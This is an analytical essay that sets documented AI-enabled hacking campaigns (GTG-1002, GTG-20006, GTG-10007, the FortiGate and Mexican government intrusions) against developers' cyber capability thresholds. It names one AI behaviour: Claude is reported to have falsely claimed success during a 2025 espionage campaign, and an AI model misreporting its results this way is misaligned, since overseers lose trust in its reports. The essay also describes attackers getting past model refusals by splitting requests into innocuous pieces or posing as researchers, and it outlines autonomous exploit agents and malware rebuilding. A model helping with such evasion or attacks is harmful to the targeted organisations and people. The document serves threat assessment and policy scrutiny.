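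When Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February, it deleted the Cyber Operations entry, the same day it first made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff. The deletion fits neither interpretation well. If Anthropic had realised that its cyber assessments were too low, or had simply seen its models improve quickly, one would expect it to strengthen the entry or turn it into a threshold.

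## Anthropic's 2026 data on malicious users

The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 were two of an unknown number of operations. In June 2026, three members of Anthropic's staff published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a much broader study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related abuse. It reported that the share of these accounts posing at least a medium risk had risen from about 33 to 56 percent within a year. In September, Anthropic published new case studies, some of them more serious than anything it had described in 2025.

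### How the researchers chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned them between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but the researchers included only those for which they had enough detail to classify what the user had done.

The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the methods in each summary to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which groups attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims called tactics. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

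They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clearly the user meant harm, how skilled the user was, other intelligence about the user, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators |

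"Vulnerability" here means the part of the score that concerns the model, not a weakness in the victim's network. Coding agents and direct access from a user's own software score highest on it because both allow automation.

The ranking of accounts doesn't depend much on Claude's grades of users' skill. When the researchers removed those grades, the accounts stayed in nearly the same order. This matters because Claude inferred each user's skill from their prompts and tools, and could easily be wrong.

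Security specialists often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, which gives a score of zero if any one is zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that a user who had written working malware would still receive a substantial score even if no victim had been found. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but they acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

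### Why a high risk score is not a cyber level

The risk score measures what one user did with a model, not what the model can do. Two people could ask the same model for the same help and receive different scores because one was more skilled or tried harder to hide. The vulnerability part of the score comes closer to measuring capability, but it also depends on the interface, and the published results use the combined total.

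The score doesn't measure uplift either, although the researchers sometimes discuss it as if it did. None of its parts compares what users did with what they could have done without Claude, so an expert who saved a week and a beginner who did something they couldn't do before could receive the same score.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had a risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, compared with a median of 16 techniques for all accounts, but several low-risk users used more than 30. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

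Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let Claude carry out many steps in succession. This is plausible, but the score has no separate component for autonomy, so GTG-1002's score of 100 doesn't measure how much the scaffold mattered. GTG-1002 also reached the maximum score with only a handful of confirmed intrusions, and an attack that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could score no higher. A score of 100 is therefore compatible with Anthropic's earlier statements that its models lacked cyber capabilities that posed a catastrophic risk.

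### What most of the accounts used Claude for

Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 574 used Claude to develop tools, and nearly all of those wrote malware. About 65 percent used it to disguise code or files, and 55 percent to disable or get around security software.

Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. This was the strongest sign of a high-risk user of any technique. These accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

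Movement through a network is one of the main things cyber ranges test, but the low figure doesn't establish that the models were bad at it. Many users may never have got into a network, and those who did may have been content with ordinary tools. The figure also measures how many accounts used Claude for this purpose, not how many succeeded. It does show that GTG-1002 was not alone in giving Claude this kind of task.

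### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the study to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier, and report that more users of low or middling skill were working inside live networks. Their data are consistent with that interpretation, but several other changes could have produced much of the rise.

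The sample includes only users who left enough evidence to classify. A coding agent leaves a record of its commands and their results, which is easier to classify than a short conversation about malware. About 80 percent of the sampled users had misused Claude Code, and this selection may explain part of that share. If more hackers switched to agents in the second half, more of the riskier hackers would have left enough detail to enter the sample.

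The researchers acknowledge that better detection could have had a similar effect. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign near the middle of the study and improved its cyber classifiers afterwards, so it may have caught dangerous users it would previously have missed. The classifiers also contribute to the impact part of the score, so changing them could have raised the score even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

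New models could also have raised the scores. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the second half. The score is higher when a model is better able to help, so the same request could have scored higher in February than it would have the previous spring. That would be a real increase in capability, but not one that Anthropic had understated, because the company had published better test results for the newer models. The researchers don't break down the trend by model.

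Users' techniques changed much less than their scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching for accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent more common, while tool development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. These changes fit the researchers' account of a move towards live operations. However, the researchers called the shift "subtle", a word that hardly fits a 22.6-point rise in the share of riskier accounts.

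The risk categories may have made a modest change in scores look dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve, a uniform increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share above a fixed cut-off from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. That would be about six points per account if the standard deviation were 10 points. A somewhat better model and slightly more sensitive classifiers might together account for that increase, without any change in the attackers.

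The researchers also say that more people are using AI for hacking, but they report only the proportions in each risk category, not the number of accounts in each half. Even those counts would be hard to interpret, because they would depend on how many users Anthropic caught and how many left enough detail.

### The Russian espionage group GTG-20006

The case studies Anthropic published in September cover activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical ones. It says attackers across the hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but it does not specify the model family or version each group used. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

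Anthropic also tried to assess uplift by considering the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Its conclusions were qualitative, and it published no estimate of what the same people could have done on their own.

GTG-20006 is the most extensive hacking case. According to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in the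 group's plans or reconnaissance.

The confirmed thefts included the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and a complete software kit for a drone vision system. The group then spent several days working out how the product was built. In another part of the campaign, it obtained mail records from at least eight organisations. In North Africa, it took over the central account server of a government technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it redirect guests to malicious software.

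The group used AI at every stage. Agents researched targets, ran phishing campaigns, executed commands on some victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. However, Anthropic also lists this group as an example of operations where a person made each targeting decision, so the agents' independence was mostly in carrying out the work.

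Anthropic's claim about uplift rests largely on agents automatically rebuilding malware. Attackers used to have to spend time replacing malware once defenders learned to recognise it. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden to defenders, although it says attackers can outpace them "at least in theory". It does not report how often the agents succeeded or how long the rebuilt malware went undetected.

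If the attribution to Midnight Blizzard is correct, the operators belonged to a group that was hacking governments long before language models could help. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that Claude gave anyone new skills. It is better evidence that Claude made experts faster. That speedup fits the threat model about expert groups in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, but applying the model here would require knowing how much the group could have stolen in the same months without Claude.

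Outsiders can check more of this case than they could of GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time, and Microsoft had separately investigated the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, Microsoft also found that AI had helped with a significant portion of the group's operations. This evidence makes the campaign and its heavy use of AI much harder to dismiss as marketing, but the account of how the operators and Claude divided the work still comes from Anthropic.

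### The search for new flaws by GTG-10007

The case that comes closest to a cyber capability level involves GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates studying computing and communications. CyberScoop attributes the operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes multiple operators. One of the students already had industry experience from an internship at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

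The group set up agents to look for unknown flaws in the software of security products and network devices, write exploits and test them on copies in a laboratory. The agents kept notes between sessions and worked unattended. Research on one major security product uncovered several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its laboratory. The wider effort produced working exploits for several families of devices. One workflow generated more than a dozen "possible" zero-day findings in a month.

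People built and adjusted these workflows, read the results and took part in intrusions. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It stole student data from an education technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic says the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. The agents may have obtained the Southeast Asian records with little human involvement, but Anthropic does not say whether they did.

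Anthropic says Claude meaningfully accelerated the group's research and exploit design. It argues that hacking operations used to be limited by shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them, and that groups like this one have automated the supply of exploits. This is a stronger claim than saying AI saved someone time reading files, because finding unknown flaws is one of the skills that developers' frameworks single out.

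The strength of this evidence depends on whether the flaws were confirmed and exploited. A "possible" flaw may turn out to be harmless, and Claude had falsely reported success during the 2025 espionage. The group's laboratory tests are stronger evidence, although Anthropic does not say whether the manufacturers confirmed the flaws. Anthropic reports attempts to exploit the same types of device at several governments, but does not link any successful break-in to a newly discovered flaw.

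### Two criminal groups and a hacktivist

Three other cases had fewer signs of state involvement. Anthropic says that agents in each case worked on several victims for hours or days with little supervision.

| Group | What people did | Reported results | Advantage that Anthropic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters | Set general goals and often left the details to agents | Data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider; login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Criminals could understand and exploit unfamiliar systems quickly |
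| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor | Defined the scope of attacks; some then ran unsupervised | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; attacks on roughly 30 AI companies in four days; no access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted | One working method could be reused against many companies |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Chose political targets and directed a group of agents | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets; records of donors, party members and people's political opinions | One person could do work that used to need a team |

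Anthropic says that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in the thefts from the software provider's customers, but that people directed every step in several of the report's most serious compromises. More autonomous attacks are therefore not necessarily more harmful.

The hacktivist succeeded against a third of their targets, compared with perhaps four of about 30 for GTG-1002. This gap may have more to do with the victims' defences than with any improvement in Claude. GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies and government agencies, while the hacktivist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks, some of them through their WordPress websites.

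This person used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's statement that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The most charitable explanation is that the flaw was new but of a familiar type.

### What the cards had ruled out

Anthropic did not name the model versions involved, and at least two Opus models were current during the period, so it is impossible to match any of these cases to one system card. Anthropic denied catastrophic capabilities in the Opus 4.5 card and admitted in the Opus 4.6 card that the tests were saturated, but neither statement ruled out what most of these attackers did.

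GTG-10007's discovery of unknown flaws was not surprising, because Anthropic had already reported that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could find them in open-source programs. The group also produced working exploits for several families of security devices with Opus 4.6's help, which might be more surprising because the model made even partial progress in only about 15 percent of its attempts to exploit Firefox. But browsers are usually much harder targets than office network equipment, and the group could let its agents keep trying for weeks.

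If the group combined the flaws it found into chains, the discoveries also match an example in the Cyber Operations entry of Anthropic's old policy, "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work came before it deleted the entry in February 2026. Even a match would not have crossed a threshold.

If the ShinyHunters attackers had used Sonnet 4.5, the case would contradict that model's card, because Anthropic's red teamers had found the model incapable of mostly autonomous operations. The attackers might have used it, since the period began only about two months after its release. If they had used Opus 4.5, the attack would not contradict that model's card, because Anthropic had not repeated the red teamers' claim for it.

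The best argument that the September cases exceeded the capability levels in the system cards is their number. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said it was watching for a substantial increase in small attacks by unsophisticated people. In September, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Taken literally, this means the main obstacle to such an increase is gone.

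Its examples support the sentence less well than one would expect. GTG-20006 appears to belong to an elite intelligence service, the Changsha students had relevant training, and ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts. The hacktivist is the most likely of these attackers to have been unsophisticated, but they built a custom scanner for stolen credentials, and Anthropic doesn't describe what they could do before using Claude.

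Anthropic also did not publish a count of such attacks. Martin notes that the report omits overall figures on the scale of misuse, although security experts largely praised it. Stolen access makes attacks even harder to count. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using other customers' credentials, which made the activity look like it came from those customers.

Reports from other developers since September do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two influence campaigns, not break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, does cover hacking. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google also found attackers using or testing PentAGI, a public framework for hacking agents that some of the groups in Anthropic's report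 had used. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said that most attackers were still going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

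## OpenAI's and Google's misuse reports beside their own cyber levels

In their 2025 misuse reports, OpenAI and Google drew less alarming conclusions than Anthropic did in its own. They found that attackers mostly used AI to work faster, and saw little sign that it gave them new hacking abilities. On this view, criminals can misuse a model heavily without the model coming near a cyber capability level. The argument works well for the hacking cases OpenAI described in 2025. It is weaker as a general rule, because OpenAI's High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and attackers who work much faster can attack more victims.

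### OpenAI's three hacking cases from October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described three sets of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related work.

A Russian-speaking developer used several ChatGPT accounts to work on malware that steals passwords, controls a victim's computer remotely and avoids detection. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the operators posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. It did not identify any victims.

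Another set of users wrote in Korean and worked on malware, the servers that control it, and deceptive emails about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. It was consistent with the work of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not confirm who was responsible. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware Trellix described.

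The best-documented case involved Chinese-language accounts linked to a group that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. At least one account used an email address that had reportedly also sent deceptive messages to targets. The group was interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It used ChatGPT to write emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to repair its malware. OpenAI considered the operators technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed encryption in some detail but encrypted their malware's messages with a key that never changed.

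OpenAI concluded that AI had helped this group make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and fix failures more quickly. In a short post summarizing its findings from all its cases, OpenAI said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability".

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The models did not run the Russian-speaking developer's tools, and OpenAI could not verify what the developer did outside ChatGPT, so it had little chance of observing a new capability in use. OpenAI also judged novelty partly by whether the users could have obtained the same help from public sources. That is a reasonable test of whether ChatGPT provided non-public information, but a poor test of uplift, because a particular criminal may be unable to follow instructions for writing a password stealer even if they have been public for years. OpenAI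 did not estimate what any of the three groups could have done without its models.

The cases are also poor evidence that the models were weak. OpenAI saw what people obtained from a product that refused some of their requests, whereas developers determine capability levels by testing versions that hardly ever refuse. None of the three accounts describes an AI coding agent working inside a victim's network, as Claude Code did in Anthropic's main cases. A misuse report that describes nothing alarming therefore can't confirm that a model was below High.

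### Whether working faster counts towards High

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating attacks that professionals already understand, so the level does not require novelty. OpenAI used the word "novel" at the Critical level, where one description covers new strategies for attacking hardened targets. A finding that attackers gained no novel capability is therefore more relevant to Critical than to High.

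The finding that attackers moved faster might count towards OpenAI's High level. The difficulty of writing convincing emails in a foreign language can limit how many people a spy can approach, and ChatGPT made them easier to write for the Chinese-speaking group. OpenAI's two examples of how a model could reach High both involve automation, but its wording allows for other ways.

However, speeding up one task may do little for an operation as a whole. Suppose writing emails took a fifth of the group's working time and ChatGPT eliminated that work. The same people could then run at most 25 percent more operations (1 ÷ 0.8), because they would still have to do everything else. If an agent did 80 to 90 percent of the labour, they could run five to ten times as many. Anthropic claimed a similar share for GTG-1002, although it is unclear whether the figure measures labour. An operation automated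 to that degree would be much harder to dismiss as mere efficiency under OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI's three cases more closely resemble the 25 percent example. People used ChatGPT to draft and debug, then apparently carried out any attacks themselves. OpenAI described the Chinese-speaking group's gains as incremental, and nothing in its report suggests harm on the catastrophic scale its levels are based on. OpenAI was therefore justified in treating these cases as misuse below High, though "no novel capability" was the wrong reason.

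The Chinese-speaking group also researched a more ambitious system that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to collect targets from the web and write a tailored message to each one. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group built this system or which model it would have used. If the group did build it with DeepSeek, the part of its work closest to OpenAI's High level would not be evidence of what OpenAI's models can do.

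### How Google's judgement changed

OpenAI's hacking cases involve accounts on its own services. Google Threat Intelligence Group also studies attackers who use other companies' models, and it draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit. Its reports therefore contain stronger cases, but fewer of them are relevant to Google's determinations of its own models' cyber capability levels.

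In January 2025, Google found that malicious users were gaining productivity from AI rather than new capabilities. In November, it wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". Google Threat Intelligence Group had identified the first malware that called a language model while running, for instance to rewrite its code and avoid detection. The group called this technique "still nascent".

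As of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In March, Google's Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year AI began to cause breaches directly, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that by September, Google's John Hultquist thought it safe to assume that every attacker was using AI and had benefited from it. Townsend (2026) covered Google's findings that month in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, a headline that implies enormous uplift. Google's own phrase was "a gradual maturation of tradecraft", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

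In November 2026, Google wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" but that their speed and scale created a new problem for defenders (quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). This was a narrower claim than Google had made in January 2025, when it denied that attackers gained new capabilities. Now it said only that their methods were old. Breaking into websites that have not installed a security update is an old method, but someone who could not write the necessary exploit before and now has software that writes it has gained a capability.

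### What attackers did with Gemini

The cases that involved Gemini bear on Google's determinations. In most of them, people who were already capable hackers used the model for research or programming.

APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher and asked Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets. Google did not report a break-in from this work. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions. It also tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. Gemini did not comply when the group asked for capabilities that violated Google's policies.

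Google had clearer evidence of a real attack in the case of UNC6418, a group it could not link to any country. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and Google soon saw it send deceptive messages to all of those accounts. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, which are important targets. However, finding an address is a small part of breaking into an account, and Google did not say whether any of the messages worked.

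Two later cases involved more autonomy. In September 2026, Google described Chinese spies who had used Gemini to design a framework that would examine a target, decide what to do and carry out the next task. The spies only got as far as trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Malware called PROMPTSPY, which Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May, had a working connection to Gemini. It sent a description of an Android phone's screen to a lightweight Gemini model, which returned instructions about where to tap or swipe. This let the malware operate the phone without a person guiding each step, but reading a screen layout takes little hacking skill.

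None of this comes close to meeting the cyber level that Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025, which requires enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google described no high-impact attack that Gemini helped anyone complete. Gemini may have saved these groups a good deal of time, but Google published no estimate of how much.

### Three stronger cases

Google's most serious cases involved models it did not name, or several models at once.

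| Case | Model | What the AI contributed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 report | Unknown, but probably not Gemini | Helped to find a flaw and write an exploit | Google may have stopped the attack before it began |
| Credential theft, September 2026 report | An unnamed AI coding chatbot | Planned, built and ran the campaign with an attacker's instructions | Thousands of stolen credentials in under six hours |
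| exploit_agent, November 2026 report | Several frontier models and some on the operator's own computers | Found recently fixed flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Stolen data on the operator's server, but no published number of victims |

The zero-day affected a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. It let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check. Several criminals planned to use it against many organisations, but Google found the exploit and worked with the tool's developers to disrupt the plan.

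Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Its evidence included textbook-style explanations in the code and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that language models are good at finding this type of flaw. It came from the developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it more plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

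Even if Google was right, the case does not quite match OpenAI's description of a model "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The flaw was relevant to a real operation, but Google said only that AI had supported the work, so people may have done much of it.

The credential theft involved much more automation. According to Help Net Security, the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. AI agents ran the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched internet addresses without manual help. Unlike Help Net Security, ITPro says the attackers also used AI agents to get into the cloud system, which would give the AI a larger part in the intrusion.

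The six-hour figure would be more useful with an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind had a level for models that cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Judged on time alone, six hours would meet that test only if the attacker would otherwise have needed at least 60 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. That seems possible for someone who had to build the software as well as run it. But the work also took resources other than time, and thousands of stolen credentials do not amount to a high-impact attack unless somebody uses them for one.

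### An automated attacker and the level Google removed

The third case is the hardest to dismiss as attackers using old methods faster. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. Ten weeks later, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

Its evidence came from an exposed server. Software called exploit_agent compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced security updates. It used the differences to identify the flaw each update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it at sites still running the old version. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden back doors, but it is unclear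 whether exploit_agent ran them.

Exploiting a flaw that has just been fixed is easier than finding a zero-day. Hindustan Times explains that the AI has much less to read, mainly two versions of the code and the software maker's notes. But OpenAI did not limit this part of its High level to unknown flaws or hardened targets. Software that repeatedly turns updates into working attacks on live websites fits OpenAI's wording well, if it succeeds often enough to matter.

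Even so, this doesn't contradict any particular determination. The server was connected to several frontier and local models, and Google did not say which of them wrote the successful exploits. OpenAI had already placed recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High, so the case would call OpenAI's determinations into question only if the exploits came from an older model that it had judged to be below High.

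Of Google's cyber levels, Google DeepMind's old autonomy level most resembles the activity described in "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report. That level covered weakly defended targets, and a website that has not installed an available update is a fairly good example of one. Google DeepMind removed the level in September 2025, 14 months before the report.

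Google also reported limits to this advance. The publicly available attack frameworks it studied can find and exploit simple flaws, but they leave traces that make them easier to catch. AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online. A large amount of attack code therefore doesn't mean that many attacks succeeded.

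Some of the bottlenecks Google identified have little to do with what a model can do. Google named the cost of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, and some attackers get around it by stealing other people's access. Mandiant investigated several such thefts in 2026, and some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day. Stolen access can increase the number of attacks without any change in the model, so greater scale alone does not show that a model has reached High.

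The total number of attacks would be better evidence, but the available figures are hard to interpret. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, nearly three times the 2025 average of 8 a month. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but one month is a small sample, and the count doesn't measure how much damage the exploits did or what share of them attackers would have found without AI.

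### Determinations made in the same months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. All of its earlier models, including those available during the October 2025 cases, had launched without being treated as High. The GPT-5.3-Codex launch drew a complaint about missing safeguards.

The misuse reports from that month gave no sign of the change. One week after the launch, Google reported that it had seen no breakthroughs among state groups. On 25 February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stressed that malicious users typically combine AI with traditional tools. Its examples of those tools were websites and social media accounts, which are more typical of scams and influence campaigns than of hacking. OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), described scammers who used ChatGPT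 to make their messages more engaging and fluent.

OpenAI therefore moved to High without waiting for a criminal to demonstrate the capability, which supports the distinction between misuse and capability. If a model can warrant High treatment while known attackers still use AI for routine work, the absence of impressive attacks in misuse reports gives developers only weak evidence that a model is below High.

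The same was true of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. OpenAI announced this on 1 September 2026, two days before it began to release the model. Outside criminals had not yet been able to misuse Astra, so any misuse that influenced the decision must have involved earlier models. A week later, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in real use.

Both companies have explained how they use what they learn from misuse, and neither explanation mentions changing a determination. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its safety teams used this information to improve threat models, detection, policies and the behaviour of its models. Google said in February 2026 that Google DeepMind had used its findings to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that protect it. Better threat models could eventually affect a determination, because they help a developer decide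 what to test. But neither company's misuse reports show whether real attacks influenced the decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, or any determination for Gemini.

Google came closer to connecting the two subjects in its November report, which presented the safeguards on its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Hindustan Times, Google designed them to block requests for working exploits and malware, and they include classifiers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. The safeguards address the kind of activity Google had just described, but they don't show whether Google thinks Carbon has reached its cyber level, since a developer can add protections at any level.

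## Intrusions documented by security firms

Attackers sometimes leave their working files on servers that anyone can open. Two investigations published in February 2026 were based on such files. Amazon traced a campaign against firewalls in more than 55 countries, and the Israeli start-up Gambit Security found a hacker's conversations with Claude about breaking into the Mexican government. Outsiders can use files like these to check what a developer reports about its own model, because they can include an attacker's notes, tools and records of using several companies' models.

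### Firewalls with weak passwords

According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's server during routine work. It held AI-written attack plans, source code and victims' firewall settings, all unencrypted.

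The attacker searched the internet for exposed firewall management pages and tried common passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and details of the network behind it, which helped the attacker get further into that network. In several organisations, the attacker took over Active Directory, the system that manages staff accounts on many office networks, and copied all its login data. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware.

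The attacker used models from at least two companies. One model wrote tools and planned attacks, and another helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and working logins, and asked how to reach the remaining machines.

AWS rated the operator's own skill as low to medium. The operator could run standard tools but couldn't compile custom exploits, fix failed ones or improvise when a plan didn't match the network. The operator therefore fits Anthropic's threat model of small attacks by unsophisticated people better than the 2025 extortionist does.

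The 600 firewalls are weak evidence of uplift, because criminals already had automatic password guessers and the total depends heavily on how many owners chose poor passwords. AI's contribution is easier to see in the attacker's software. AWS thought so many custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team, but it also found the main scouting tool was crude and failed in unusual conditions.

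AWS didn't name the AI companies, and its post includes no response from them. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, which draws on the security blog Cyber and Ramen, identifies two of the models as Claude and DeepSeek. The server had folders labelled "claude" that contained saved prompts and results, along with a settings file that approved some of the agent's actions in advance. Its logs covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries, a count of the targets the attacker's software processed rather than the networks the attacker entered.

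### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Gambit found the Mexican case while testing new ways to observe hackers online, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). It published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make them sound important. But Anthropic investigated the findings and banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that a hacker used Claude in this way.

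Gambit followed up with a technical report in April. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary by another security company, says a single operator attacked nine government organisations between late December and mid-February. (Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group.) The operator gave Claude Code 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, and the agent ran 5,317 commands. Claude Code generated about 75 percent of the commands run remotely on victims' systems.

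This is about five commands per prompt and 120 prompts per organisation. Anthropic estimated that people made only four to six critical decisions per campaign in the 2025 espionage. Prompts and critical decisions aren't directly comparable, because many prompts are trivial, but an operator who wrote more than a thousand prompts was closely involved. Thomson Reuters quotes Gambit as calling the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation". Gambit's 75 percent figure is easier to interpret than Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent because it counts only commands, although it counts routine and decisive commands equally.

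The operator was not a complete novice. They began preparing in November, before the main attacks, and their preparations included a structured project and a list of commands that the agent could run. However, the operator asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and used the answers to continue. This is fairly good evidence of uplift, since Claude filled gaps in the operator's knowledge during a real intrusion.

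The victims' defences were often poor. Some systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and the attacker used exploits for 20 publicly catalogued flaws. At the federal tax authority, the attacker could run code on a live government server about 40 minutes after Claude's initial refusal. Claude edited one script eight times in seven minutes. This shows how quickly Claude could learn from its failures, but not that it could break into a well-maintained system.

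Some of the alleged victims dispute the account.

| Organisation | What the attacker took, according to Gambit | Organisation's response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Dismissed the reported breach |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected |

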